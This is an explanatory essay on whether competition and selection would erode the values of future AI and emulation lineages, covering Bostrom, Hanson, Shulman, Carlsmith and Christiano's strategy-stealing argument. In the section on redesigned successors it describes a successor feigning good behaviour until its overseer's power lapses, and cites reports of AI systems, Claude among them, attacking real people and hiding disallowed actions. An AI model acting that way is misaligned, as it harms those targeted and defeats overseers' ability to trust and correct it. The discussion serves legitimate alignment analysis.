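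Some other things that people value might survive for the same reason. Growth-maximisers would keep investigating the world for as long as knowledge gave them an advantage, so some kind of curiosity would probably last. Cooperation is often useful too, although Carlsmith doubts that this would protect anyone too weak to offer something in return. He is less hopeful that pleasure would survive. Some people find beauty in anything that works well, such as a gazelle, but Carlsmith doesn't think missiles, which also work well, are very beautiful. Competitors might also keep changing their strategies, which would make their world as varied as an ecosystem.

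Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a machine could feel joy if its makers carefully designed it to, but is unlikely to otherwise. Hanson replies that joy and happiness seem likely to be common. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects even AIs with unintended goals to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts. If he is right about the first such AIs, we could still infer little from that about their successors after thousands of rounds of selection.

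Competition will tend to remove consciousness if it uses resources and useful abilities don't require it. But if consciousness always accompanies self-modelling, competition will preserve it wherever self-modelling minds do best. This possibility answers Bostrom's second scenario better than his first, because the outsourcing in the first could divide memory, planning and introspection among many systems, none of which has a model of the whole.

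In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith argues that selection could defeat the further hope that highly intelligent minds would work out what is good and pursue it, even if there are moral truths that motivate whoever understands them. He compares morality to an imaginary branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes people more powerful. Selection generally favours minds that are good at mathematics, but here it would favour minds that got that branch wrong. Similarly, if caring less about morality gave any advantage, selection would eventually produce minds that know what is right but are too weak-willed to do it. The interviewer suggests that the winner could reflect on morality after seizing every star. Carlsmith agrees that this might work if competition ended before it had destroyed the winner's motive to do so.

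### When is a change a loss?

The same future can be a catastrophe or a success depending on what somebody values.

| What survives | If only happiness matters | If a varied human life matters | If only the lineage's growth matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich economy with no conscious minds | Everything is lost | Everything is lost | Nothing is lost |
| Conscious workers who suffer | Worse than an empty world | Nearly everything is lost | Nothing is lost |
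| Contented workers without love or play | Little is lost | A great deal is lost | Nothing is lost |
| Conscious, inquisitive minds that want only to grow | It depends on how happy they are | Much is lost, but not all | Nothing is lost |

Bostrom rejects the idea that the winners deserve the world because they are fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, he says, it would have proved fitter than mammals, but the outcome would not be good.

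The fact that competition produced us doesn't show that it will continue to produce good results. Bostrom notes that only planets where evolution went well have anyone to look back on it. Even if 99.9% of planets with life had lost it early, observers on the remaining planets would see a long record of progress. Carlsmith imagines a small fish that creates a middle-sized one, which could go on to create a big fish that would eat the middle one. The middle fish can be glad that the process got as far as it did and still want the process to stop.

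### Hanson's case for accepting change

Hanson thinks that people who fear such changes are asking for something no generation has ever had. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) argues that values have always changed, and changed faster whenever human abilities grew faster. As the pace increases, more change fits into each lifetime, so older people increasingly live alongside younger and more powerful people whose values they dislike. Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* summarises Hanson as also arguing that past values changed mainly through competition, chance and new technology, rather than through reasoning. Hanson expects that even without AI, people ten generations from now will have very different values from ours.

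*Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts Hanson's debate about this with the researcher Katja Grace. Grace suggested that AIs could have any values at all, while biology keeps human values within limits. Hanson replied that anthropology shows how flexible people are, and that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He wanted to agree on how far human values could change before discussing what to do about it.

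The reply in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* is that earlier humans would not have endorsed the changes either. A long history of unwelcome change shows that such change is hard to prevent, not that it is welcome. Carlsmith draws the opposite conclusion from Hanson's premise. If human values would drift by default until the future was worthless to us, anyone who cares about that future has a reason to steer it more.

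Hanson also argues, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), that human-level AIs will literally be our descendants. He says that for at least ten thousand years, most of the inheritance that shapes people's behaviour has been cultural. AIs are now inheriting laughter, love, art, law and much else, and will pass it on to the AIs they help to build. He adds that selection favours creatures that support their descendants, including very different ones. He therefore compares fighting AIs because they are strange to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those at home.

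Hanson bases this on a general definition of descendants in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. A descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to, and that tends to cause more things of the same kind. A novel counts if it influences other novels. Even a pebble counts if another pebble set it moving, although such a lineage soon ends. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit the most from us, need our help, do the least harm to other descendants and seem likely to spread widely.

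Several readers answered that people care about particular people and about shared traits, such as the capacity for human-like experience, and don't love their children for fitting a definition. Another reader, commenting on *More On Evolved Values*, said that nobody would be happy to have a million children if they were mindless frogs. These replies are strong because Hanson's argument moves from what selection favours to what people should want, but Bostrom's plague also leaves many descendants, and that doesn't make it desirable.

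Hanson's predictions are also in tension. He expects the first generations of AIs to inherit love and laughter, but *On Evolved Values* predicts that later generations, including artificial minds, would knowingly value having more descendants. If they lived under a government that controlled reproduction, they would learn to please it, but only as a means to that end. So even if AIs share our sense of humour at first, they might not keep it, which matters to anyone who accepts them for that reason. Hanson allows that maximising reproduction might also serve other values in some conditions, but he doubts that they would last.

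He is more persuasive when he challenges people to explain why AIs are a special case. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning would condemn any descendants whom selection or training had changed. When some people objected that AIs might change faster, he answered that clock time matters less than how much the minds involved have experienced. Bostrom could accept this, since his paper applies the same worry to human descendants.

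### Drift that Hanson does not accept

In his more recent essays, Hanson objects to some changes in values. He uses "cultural drift" to mean change in norms that selection no longer keeps in check, which is narrower than value drift in general. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that the world's cultures now change faster, vary less and face weaker selection than they used to. He thinks one result is falling fertility, which will eventually shrink the population and halt innovation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as feeling "betrayed and adrift" after losing trust in a culture he loved.

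He proposes more selection as the cure. Subsistence wages would put the cultures of digital minds under the same harsh pressures that our ancestors faced. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let capitalism shape AI cultures even though they would not let it shape their own. But he thinks people might love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they force them to keep human values. He therefore wants people to accept AIs whose values change about as much as human values would have changed without digital minds.

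In *The End of Culture*, Hanson goes further and proposes deliberately steering human culture as well. People would have to value adaptation, meaning the long-run success of their group, more than they do now, and he considers this the hardest part of his plan. He is recommending that we change our values to fit the competition better, whereas a critic of Bostrom's second scenario might hope to show that competition would leave them alone.

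One reader asked why anyone should want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to stop serving humans. Hanson's answer rests on his belief that a civilisation that stopped evolving would probably rot. *On Evolved Values* therefore concludes that stopping would do more harm than good.

Some people share his dislike of stagnation without accepting whatever selection produces. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, credits competition between groups with the rise of large-scale cooperation and warns against fixing values too early. Carlsmith also wants deep change, because he thinks present morality is incoherent and often ignored in practice, but he wants people to reach new values through learning and reflection. Under selection, a value spreads if it helps its holders grow, even if nobody has thought of a good reason to hold it.

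### Growth as the goal

The philosopher Nick Land takes a starker view, as Carlsmith describes him. Land thinks capitalism already tends towards valuing power and growth for their own sake, so growth-maximisers would complete a familiar process. Carlsmith contrasts him with the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected evolution to lead to an "Omega point" that united complexity, consciousness and love.

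Today's markets give Land's prediction only partial support. Firms that reinvest successfully tend to grow, but their owners can still spend the profits on their families or on music. Carlsmith notes that markets respond to people's wishes in proportion to their wealth. If owners who cared only about growth came to hold most of the wealth, production would follow their wishes, and hardly anyone might work to provide what people with little money want.

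Someone could accept all of this as a forecast and still hate the result. Carlsmith acknowledges that people could be happy about a world of growth-maximisers if they valued strength and expansion for their own sake, but he does not find that appealing. People who already have those values would lose nothing in such a world, but the fact that the values are likely to win does not give anyone else a reason to adopt them.

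## What would it cost to check that copies and successors keep their values?

An agent that values anything besides growth has to pass those values on to every copy and successor, and has to notice when this fails. The verification cost is the resources and delay that this checking takes. If it is high, a lineage that checks carefully could lose to one that doesn't, even if its values don't slow it down in any other way. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, records a similar distinction from a talk by Carlsmith, between the burden of developing and deploying an AI with the intended values and any disadvantage the values themselves may impose, for example by forbidding some ways of winning.

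How much checking costs depends on what the lineage is doing, and the scenarios described so far involve different operations.

| What the lineage does | What somebody has to check | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a mind exactly | Whether two files are identical | A colonisation race in which technology has stopped improving |
| Runs a copy that learns | Whether experience has changed what the copy wants | An economy of emulated workers |
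| Designs a different successor | Whether a new kind of mind has the old values | Minds that rent or replace their own parts, and any race in which technology is still improving |

### Exact copies

Computers protect data with error-correcting codes, which add spare bits so that a machine can find and repair damaged ones. The simplest code stores each bit several times and uses the majority value. If each stored bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of seven about once in 3 million times. Better codes need much less space. According to the noisy-channel theorem, about 9% more bits would be enough in this case to make errors as rare as anyone likes, provided the message is long enough.

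A hash can then catch almost any error that remains. It is a short string of bits that a computer calculates from a whole file, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated string. To check a copy, the computer calculates its hash and compares it with the original's. A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible values, so a random error has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of producing the right one. If a civilisation made a billion copies of a mind for each of 10^21 stars, and every copy contained an error, the chance that even one would pass the check is about 1 in 10^47. These odds apply to accidents, but a saboteur who could alter the copy might also alter the hash on record, so the lineage would have to keep that record where a saboteur couldn't change it.

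Errors can also occur while a mind is running. *AGI and lock in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a study of whether advanced AI could keep values stable for a very long time, describes a remedy from the 1950s. Several processors carry out each part of a calculation, and the most common answer goes on to the next part. The duplication needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of 10^30 steps needs about twice as much as one of 10^15. The method assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor could destroy every processor in a building at once, so the lineage also needs copies in distant places.

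Bostrom accepts that advanced civilisations could reduce copying errors to negligible levels. He adds that they could encrypt the control systems of self-copying machines so that almost any random change would stop the machine from working, rather than produce a working mutant. Selection would then have almost no accidental variants to act on.

In Hanson's 1998 model of a colonization race, technology is fixed and every generation repeats the same cycle, so exact copying may be all that a lineage needs to keep its values. Instructions about later goals add almost nothing to a probe's mass, and checking them need not slow the probe, because it can do this during its years in flight. If colonists instead paused for one second at each stop to compare hashes, a lineage that made a billion hops would lose about 32 years, which could be enough for a rival from a neighbouring star to win.

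Identical copies don't always want the same outcome, however. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly about the person who has them. If an emulation wants above all to be happy, each of its copies will want its own happiness, and they may fight over the same computer even though their values haven't drifted.

### Copies that learn

An emulated lawyer starts to differ from her copies on the first day of work, because she reads different cases, makes different friends and hears different arguments about how to live. Bostrom thinks that ordinary personal growth or exposure to new ideas could turn someone into a growth-maximiser even if they showed no sign of it at the start. Comparing file hashes can't reveal this, because learning changes the file whether or not it changes her values.

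Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes limiting the time copies have to change. A group saves an emulation's state, runs copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observes their software directly. If the results are good, the saved state becomes a template. Copies of the template work for a short period, then the group deletes them and starts fresh copies from the same state, so any drift lasts for one work period at most.

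Testing a template can take a lot of labour and still add little to the total if many copies use it. Suppose testing takes 1,000 worker-years. If copies fill a million jobs for a year, testing adds 0.1% to the labour required. If they fill only 100 jobs for a year, testing takes ten times as much labour as the jobs themselves.

The workers have to accept deletion, as Hanson expects ems to do when they make short-lived spurs. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Some members might accept deletion because they regard a copy from the night before as themselves. Others might be willing to die for the group, as soldiers are for their country, provided that somebody else took up their commitments. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical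 one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

Resetting the workers discards whatever they learned. Hanson's main objection, in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), is that this could greatly reduce innovation. If copies specialise in different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into a single mind. The group could use one template for everything, but the best all-round worker may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Shulman allows for new snapshots after a copy has learned something useful, but a new snapshot is a changed mind, so the group would have to test it again or accept some risk. Workers could instead leave notes for their replacements, but these could pass on a new political cause as well as a better legal argument.

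Resets would also make some values harder to fulfill. A music lover who returned to the same saved state every evening would keep loving music but never get to know a new piece. Two friends reset in the same way could stay fond of each other for a thousand years without their friendship growing any deeper.

### Why resets could make a group more competitive

Shulman expects superorganisms to outcompete individualists despite these losses, because deleting and replacing workers has other uses. People do much better work when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. A group could save an emulation at its best and start every short task from that state. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks under about an hour. If a group used a tenth of its computers for testing but got twice as much work out of the rest, it would still do 80% more work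 than a careless group of the same size.

The group could also experiment on itself by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, building the next template from those that did best and deleting the others. Shulman considers this the larger benefit, because the improvements accumulate. Members with stable shared aims would also not flood the market with copies of an improved worker, so the group could profit from its discoveries without relying on patents. In an economy where most workers barely earn enough to cover their running costs, even a small productivity advantage would let the group outbid its competitors for computers.

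In his grimmer example, one side in a war can destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attackers. Individualists would regard this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies once it had captured enough hardware. It might therefore see the losses as little different from an ordinary day's deletions.

Hanson doubts that shared values are worth so much. Organisms, families and firms all enforce some loyalty, but they achieve much less on large scales than on small ones. Sharing values doesn't guarantee good coordination, and agents can cooperate without shared values through property, contracts and trade. An em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, which requires far less than devotion to a group. He also suspects that humans could not become much more loyal without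 losing something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson's points count mainly against Shulman's further claim that superorganisms could merge into a single world power. A lineage can keep its values without running the world. Hanson also agrees that copies of one intensely trained em might do all the work within some range of tasks, and that this would make it easier for them to agree on values. Frequent resets could keep those workers' values stable with no net loss. Resets are less promising for research, management and other work in which workers improve over many years.

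Profitable resets would preserve only the values the template already had. They would also favour templates that accept deletion and put the group first. Shulman notes that even someone who cared only about her own future copies would want to change them to care about one another. The first template might then be made loyal to the group, with the founder's approval, before it went to work.

### Successors with a new design

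A lineage that designs a better mind can't check that it exactly matches the old one, or rely on tests of the old one. Bostrom warns that connecting modules from different minds, or adding new abilities, could have combined effects that nobody fully predicts. Refusing all such changes would avoid this danger, but he thinks it might require a "fossilized world" in which nobody may experiment or reorganise society. The lineage would also fall behind rivals that kept improving. Shulman expects emulations at subsistence to face pressure to adopt changes that raise productivity but also raise the risk of insanity or altered values, since a group that declined might no longer be able to pay for its computers.

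Checking would be easier if a mind kept its values separate from everything else. As Hanson understands him, Shulman pictures values as a fairly small file that every part of a large mind can consult. Engineers could then improve the rest of the mind and use a hash to confirm that the file had not changed. Hanson answers that values may be hard to separate from the other contents of a mind. Parts that adapt to different local conditions may develop different values, and finding the differences could take a lot of resources. Even if the file stayed the same, a more intelligent mind could interpret it in a new way.

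A lineage could preserve the meaning of its values better by storing whole minds. Finnveden and colleagues point out that we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology, but a future institution could ask a stored mind. Bostrom suggests a similar "safety pact", in which you give agents you trust the power to reverse a change to yourself if they judge that you would not have approved of it beforehand. You grant this power before making the change, and one of these agents could be an unmodified copy of you.

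Keeping an unmodified copy takes few resources, but the copy may be a poor judge of a much more capable successor. It might not understand the successor's reasoning, and a successor that wanted to keep its altered values would have a motive to behave well until the copy's power as overseer expired. Present AI developers can't reliably instil values or check them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's AI model Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team also worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

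Small risks also add up over repeated redesigns. If each redesign has a 0.1% chance of losing the founders' values, a lineage has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of keeping them through 10,000 redesigns. If the chance starts at 0.1% and halves each time, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%. Bostrom similarly proposes that a single authority governing a colonising civilisation could require stricter checks on offspring as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. That chance would have to fall quickly, because if the number of descendants doubled with every redesign while the chance of failure halved, the expected number of defectors in each round would stay the same.

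Redesigns may eventually stop, because once a civilisation has invented all the important technologies, it has no better design to adopt and can go back to exact copying. The burden and risks of checking new designs therefore fall mainly in the period of rapid invention, which might be short compared with the race to colonise.

### How much checking can a lineage afford?

None of these writers calculates how large a recurring cost a lineage could bear, so the threshold below is an original illustration that rests on simple assumptions. Two lineages start with equal resources. The careless one doesn't check its descendants, while the careful one loses a fraction c of its growth rate to checking. By the time the careless lineage has doubled N times, the careful one has doubled (1 − c)N times. The careless lineage is then larger by a factor of

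lead = 2^N / 2^((1 − c)N) = 2^(cN)

The lead reaches a factor of two when c = 1/N. It is small when c is well below 1/N and disastrously large when c is several times higher.

If the roughly 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe average 50 billion stars each, they contain 10^21 stars. Growing from one star to 10^21 takes about 70 doublings, which puts the threshold at about 1.4%.

| Growth lost to checking (c) | Lead of the careless lineage after 70 doublings | Careful lineage's share of the total |
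|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 49% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 5% | 11 | 8% |
| 10% | 126 | 0.8% |

A one-time delay leaves a lineage behind its rival by a fixed ratio. If testing its first template delays a lineage by one doubling, it will be half as large as its rival at every later stage. Twenty redesigns that each caused a delay of a tenth of a doubling would add up to two doublings and leave it a quarter as large.

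The threshold also becomes much less strict if one round of testing serves the whole lineage. Suppose testing takes 10% of growth during the first doubling, and each later round takes the same amount of work. The lineage is twice as large the next time, so testing takes only 5% of its growth, then 2.5%, and so on. The losses total less than a fifth of a doubling, and the careless lineage's lead never exceeds a factor of 1.15, compared with 126 when testing always takes 10% of growth. A lineage could get close to this result if its members used the same few designs everywhere. If they kept redesigning themselves to suit local conditions, each place would need separate tests, and the amount of testing would grow as fast as the lineage.

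Colonists could not double at a steady rate all the way to 10^21 stars, because the speed of light limits how quickly they reach new ones. Once a civilisation is spreading outwards at a constant speed, its territory grows with the cube of the distance it has covered. If checking slowed a careful civilisation's expansion by 10%, it would hold 73% as much territory at any given time as it would have without checking. If checking slowed it by 1%, it would hold 97% as much. These losses are much smaller than the ones in the table, but they assume that nobody else is competing for the same stars. If a careless rival set out from nearby, even a 1% loss of speed would let the rival claim almost everything first.

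Even a small slowdown from checking would matter if lineages kept competing after the expansion. Suppose that the stars are all taken but lineages still replace one another whenever one can use resources more productively. The total no longer grows, but N keeps rising with the number of times the careless lineage could have doubled. If checking slows growth by 1% (c = 1%), the careful lineage would shrink to 1% of the total after about 660 potential doublings. An economy that doubled every month, as Hanson forecasts for ems, would go through that many in 55 years. A lineage might therefore keep its values across the reachable universe despite a slowdown that would ruin it within a biological human lifetime in an em economy.

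The comparison overstates the advantage of careless lineages because it omits the losses that carelessness causes. Successors that no longer share their makers' aims may steal from them or refuse to work, and a lineage that never checks for madness will sometimes copy a mad worker a million times. The c in the formula should therefore be the cost of checking minus the losses it prevents. If Shulman is right about the productivity of superorganisms, c could be negative for work that suits them, and the careful lineage would grow faster than the careless one.

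### Founders who already want only growth

Even perfect checking that used no resources would not satisfy Bostrom, because faithful copying would also preserve the aims of any founders who already want only to expand.

Growth-maximisers might also need less checking than agents with other values, because selection would preserve their love of growth. If one of their copies comes to love music and takes time off for concerts, it will leave fewer descendants, so the change will die out without the others having to detect it. But in a music-loving lineage, copies that lose interest in music will spread unless somebody catches them. Growth-maximisers would still have to guard against copies that cheated one another.

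How soon this matters again depends on the number of doublings. Suppose one founder in a million is a growth-maximiser whose lineage grows 10% faster than the others. By the time the others had doubled 70 times, it would have about 0.013% of the total. It would be as large as all the others combined once they had doubled about 200 times, or about 2,000 times if its advantage were 1%. A single wave of expansion might end well before then, but an em economy that doubled monthly would reach 200 doublings in about 17 years and 2,000 in about 166. Bostrom's objection is therefore much more serious for societies that go on competing than for a race that ends once every star is owned.

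He sees no practical and ethical way to eliminate the growth-maximisers. He concludes that preventing dangerous variants can only be a supplementary measure, worthwhile when people can foresee a specific harm and prevent it cheaply and ethically. His example is a law against building powerful AIs with hostile goals. He thinks society would have to change which traits lead to reproductive success to protect other values permanently.

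Shulman puts more hope in the choice of founders. He suggests that people might do best to select, test and cultivate the first emulations carefully, so that the superorganisms that grow from them start with benevolent aims. Very few emulations would need to pass the tests, since a group can fill billions of jobs with copies of a few templates. But a mistake would be copied just as widely, and it would last, because the resets that preserve a benevolent template's values would also preserve a growth-maximiser's.

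## Can agents with other goals keep up by copying the fastest competitor?

A lineage that preserves its values can still lose its share of the world to a faster one. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this by expanding much as Locusts would until there is almost nothing left to claim. Paul Christiano's 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption* considers whether agents with almost any final values could similarly keep up by copying their most successful rivals. The name comes from a mathematical argument that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could open anywhere and then follow it, since an extra mark never hurts the player who has it.

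### The argument from symmetry

Christiano supposes that AIs with aims nobody intended control 1% of the world's resources and that humans control the other 99%. Humans might then hope to decide what happens to about 99% of the universe. His argument, which he takes from Jessica Taylor, is to divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AIs do, all 100 parties are in the same position and should expect the same share. The argument applies to unit-sum games, in which the players' shares always add up to one, so nobody can destroy part of the prize.

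The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AIs use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous one that captures about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, which matters because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

The assumption that agents can copy the fastest competitor is most plausible for ways of making money. An AI that works for humans can copy a rival's business plan exactly and pay the profits into its owners' account. Other strategies depend on how common the agent's values are. An agent that works only with others who share its values does better when there are many of them, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the other way around.

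Christiano also doubts that present decisions do much to change the total amount available. They might bring colonisation forward by decades, but the relevant astronomical changes take billions of years. He therefore treats the long-run future mainly as a question of how much weight each set of preferences will have. He considers the assumption a useful approximation rather than strictly true. He offers no proof of it and lists eleven ways it could fail.

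| Source of failure | Why copying may not work | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People may be able to build powerful AIs, but not AIs with the aims they want | The most important failure |
| Human generations | Nobody can ensure that later generations will share their values | The main failure in the past, but he is inclined to let later generations decide |
| Institutions | Organisations that pursue easily measured targets may be more effective than others | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
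| Fragile bodies | An AI that doesn't need living humans can threaten them with a plague | Storing people and reviving them later would work, but most would hate it |
| Manipulation | A rival can subvert an AI that obeys someone by changing what that person wants | Isolation would help, but people would lose contact with one another |
| Uneven persuasion | Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle values | More important than fragility, because it matters before powerful AI exists |
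| Threats | A minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half | Possibly a big deal |
| Recklessness | Agents who don't mind destroying the world can use productive but dangerous methods | Probably not a big deal |
| Unity | AIs with explicit goals may find it easier to form a coalition | Probably manageable |
| Simulations | Influencing the results of simulated civilisations may call for strange strategies | No clear reason for the assumption to fail |
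| Other preferences | People care about the present and may refuse to use ruthless methods | Probably small, though he is not confident |

The last failure is closest to the worry about growth. If the AIs devote all their resources to the long run and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AIs end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which is correct if people put a tenth of their wealth into a fund and never withdraw from it. But if they withdraw 1% of the fund every period, the AIs will overtake them after about 230 periods.

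In the comments, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that much of the universe's potential value could be lost through even a one-time advantage, and pointed out that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people could also fail by handing their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

### What markets select for

Economists have studied a precise version of this competition. In *Evolution and market behavior* (1992), Blume and Easley asked which traders end up with all the wealth in a market. Their *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) summarises the model and the research that followed.

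Each asset in the model pays out only if one particular event happens. Each trader has a savings rule, which sets the fraction of wealth to reinvest each period, and a portfolio rule, which divides that money among the assets. Prices depend on what all the traders do. If a single trader's rules always give the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing the savings among the assets according to the true probabilities that they will pay. Gamblers call this way of dividing money the Kelly rule.

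Two traders face the same prices, so prices cancel out when we compare them. If W is a trader's wealth, s the fraction saved, p the probability of each event and α the fraction of savings bet on it, then

average change in ln(W₁/W₂) per period = ln(s₁/s₂) + Σ p · ln(α₁/α₂)

where the sum runs over all the events.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A music lover bets 60% of her savings on heads and 40% on tails, but spends a tenth of her wealth on concerts each period. Her rival saves everything but overestimates the chance of heads and bets 80% on it. Her spending and the rival's error almost exactly cancel, since each reduces relative wealth by about 10% per period on average. If the two start with equal wealth and the rival learns the true odds, the music lover will have about 1/200 of the rival's wealth after 50 periods.

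The formula does not depend on what the wealth will eventually be used for. A trader saving to build a concert hall in a billion years can follow the same rules as one who just wants the largest possible balance, and the market will treat them identically. This supports strategy-stealing, but only for goals that can wait, because the trader who wants the concert hall must match the savings rate of her most frugal rival for as long as they compete.

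Firms face a similar conflict. Blume and Easley describe a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that aim to pay their owners as much as possible over time. Such a firm limits its reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firms most likely to survive therefore pay their owners less over time than they could.

Traders who understand the market best don't always prosper, either. If traders can't trade on every possible event, over-optimistic ones may push up the price of investments so far that well-informed ones sensibly spend more now. The well-informed traders then save too little and lose their wealth to the over-optimistic ones. An agent trying to copy the winners would have to save as if it were over-optimistic too.

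### Disadvantages that come from the values themselves

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The two can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what they eventually build. Both would gain from a treaty against racing or arming, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help agents like these make credible agreements.

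An agreement of that kind does not help against a growth-maximiser. Carlsmith imagines a growth-maximiser that reaches a new galaxy and burns it to travel 1% faster towards the next. The paperclip-maker would be appalled, because it wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips. The growth-maximiser doesn't regret the loss, and it also likes building weapons, so its opponents can't persuade it that disarming would be in its own interest.

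Several of the other failures on Carlsmith's list involve methods that some agents refuse to use. Good agents may be unwilling to lie or steal. The most effective strategy might also require tyranny or create huge amounts of suffering, in which case using it could do more harm than losing. Carlsmith points out that the success of liberal societies, which people sometimes find reassuring, provides only about a century of evidence and covers very few of the possible political systems.

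Others involve caution. An agent that never asks whether its methods cause suffering, even if the answer would horrify it, can act while a more thoughtful agent is still deliberating. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt adds that a race to launch space probes early could disadvantage people who want to reflect first. He also raises vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If agents with few resources could trigger it, a small reckless group might be able to destroy everything unless somebody policed every region.

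Carlsmith also includes agents who do not care about value drift. Unlike a careful lineage, they don't use resources to check that their copies and successors share their values. A careful lineage could copy this strategy only by giving up those checks, and its values might then disappear even if it kept its share of the stars. The careless lineage doesn't secure the future for its original values either, because its descendants may come to want many different things. Some may start checking their own copies.

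Carlsmith admits that it is a bit of a cheat to choose the competitor in each of these examples for its advantage. It would be very surprising if no possible value system had any advantage over yours, but the exceptions that matter are those involving rivals likely to exist. Such a rival might have scruples or vulnerable dependants of its own. Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A, and the winner can depend on the environment. In his example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

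### Where would growth-maximisers come from?

Somebody could build a growth-maximiser on purpose, but few people have an obvious reason to. Carlsmith worries more about a "gradient" that could produce one step by step. Someone at the talk objected that no full growth-maximisers exist yet and that the first ones would be only partly growth-maximising. Carlsmith replied that competition would still push in the same direction, because each step towards wanting power for its own sake may bring a slight advantage.

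We can use the Price equation to estimate how strong this pressure might be. In this report's own illustration, an agent's growth rate is proportional to the fraction of its income that it reinvests. Agents reinvest 90% on average and grow by about 9% per generation, while one that reinvested everything would grow by 10%. The differences in reinvestment are heritable, have a standard deviation of one percentage point and do not shrink over time. Selection then raises average reinvestment by one percentage point in about 1,100 generations. If the standard deviation is five points, this takes about 44 generations.

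Agents can reinvest more without valuing growth for its own sake. A patient music lover, for example, can reinvest everything. Valuing growth helps mainly if it keeps agents from wasting effort on deciding when to stop reinvesting, or from stopping too early. Carlsmith's gradient is therefore most plausible where agents have many chances to stop, vary in how tempted they are to do so, and go through many generations.

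Greenblatt thinks strongly growth-maximising values are unlikely among the agents who would negotiate over space. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith if they negotiate early, before selection has had time to act. If they made a lasting agreement then, they might never have to deal with a growth-maximiser. But if they first competed for thousands of generations, their early values would be a much weaker guide to who would eventually negotiate.

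### The dispute over whether racing burns resources

In April 2026 Dai returned to the subject with a small game meant to show that strategy-stealing can fail even for agents who judge actions only by their results. Players A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. B values winning at 3 and any other result at 0. A values winning at 3, B winning at 2, and both losing at 0. A might be an altruist who would rather see B in charge than the world destroyed.

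A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B would press if it got the chance, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and B wins for certain. Surrendering is best by A's own values, but only because A cares about what happens if it loses. If A cared as little about B's victory as B does about A's, A would press and win 60% of the time.

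Dai's explanation is that the game isn't unit-sum, because the players can destroy the prize. Greenblatt answered that once people have solved AI alignment, competition is mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the long run, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Another participant noted that Dai's game illustrates only part of Christiano's list, since just two of the eleven failures depend on the unit-sum condition.

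Dai gave several reasons to think that competition for space would not be unit-sum. Hanson's colonists might burn the resources they were racing for, and wars could destroy more. Even without a war, a less altruistic side could threaten mutual destruction, and a more altruistic side couldn't copy the threat. Some ways of using matter might also be more efficient at larger scales. For example, if value rose with the square of the resources an owner held, dividing everything equally between two owners would halve the total value.

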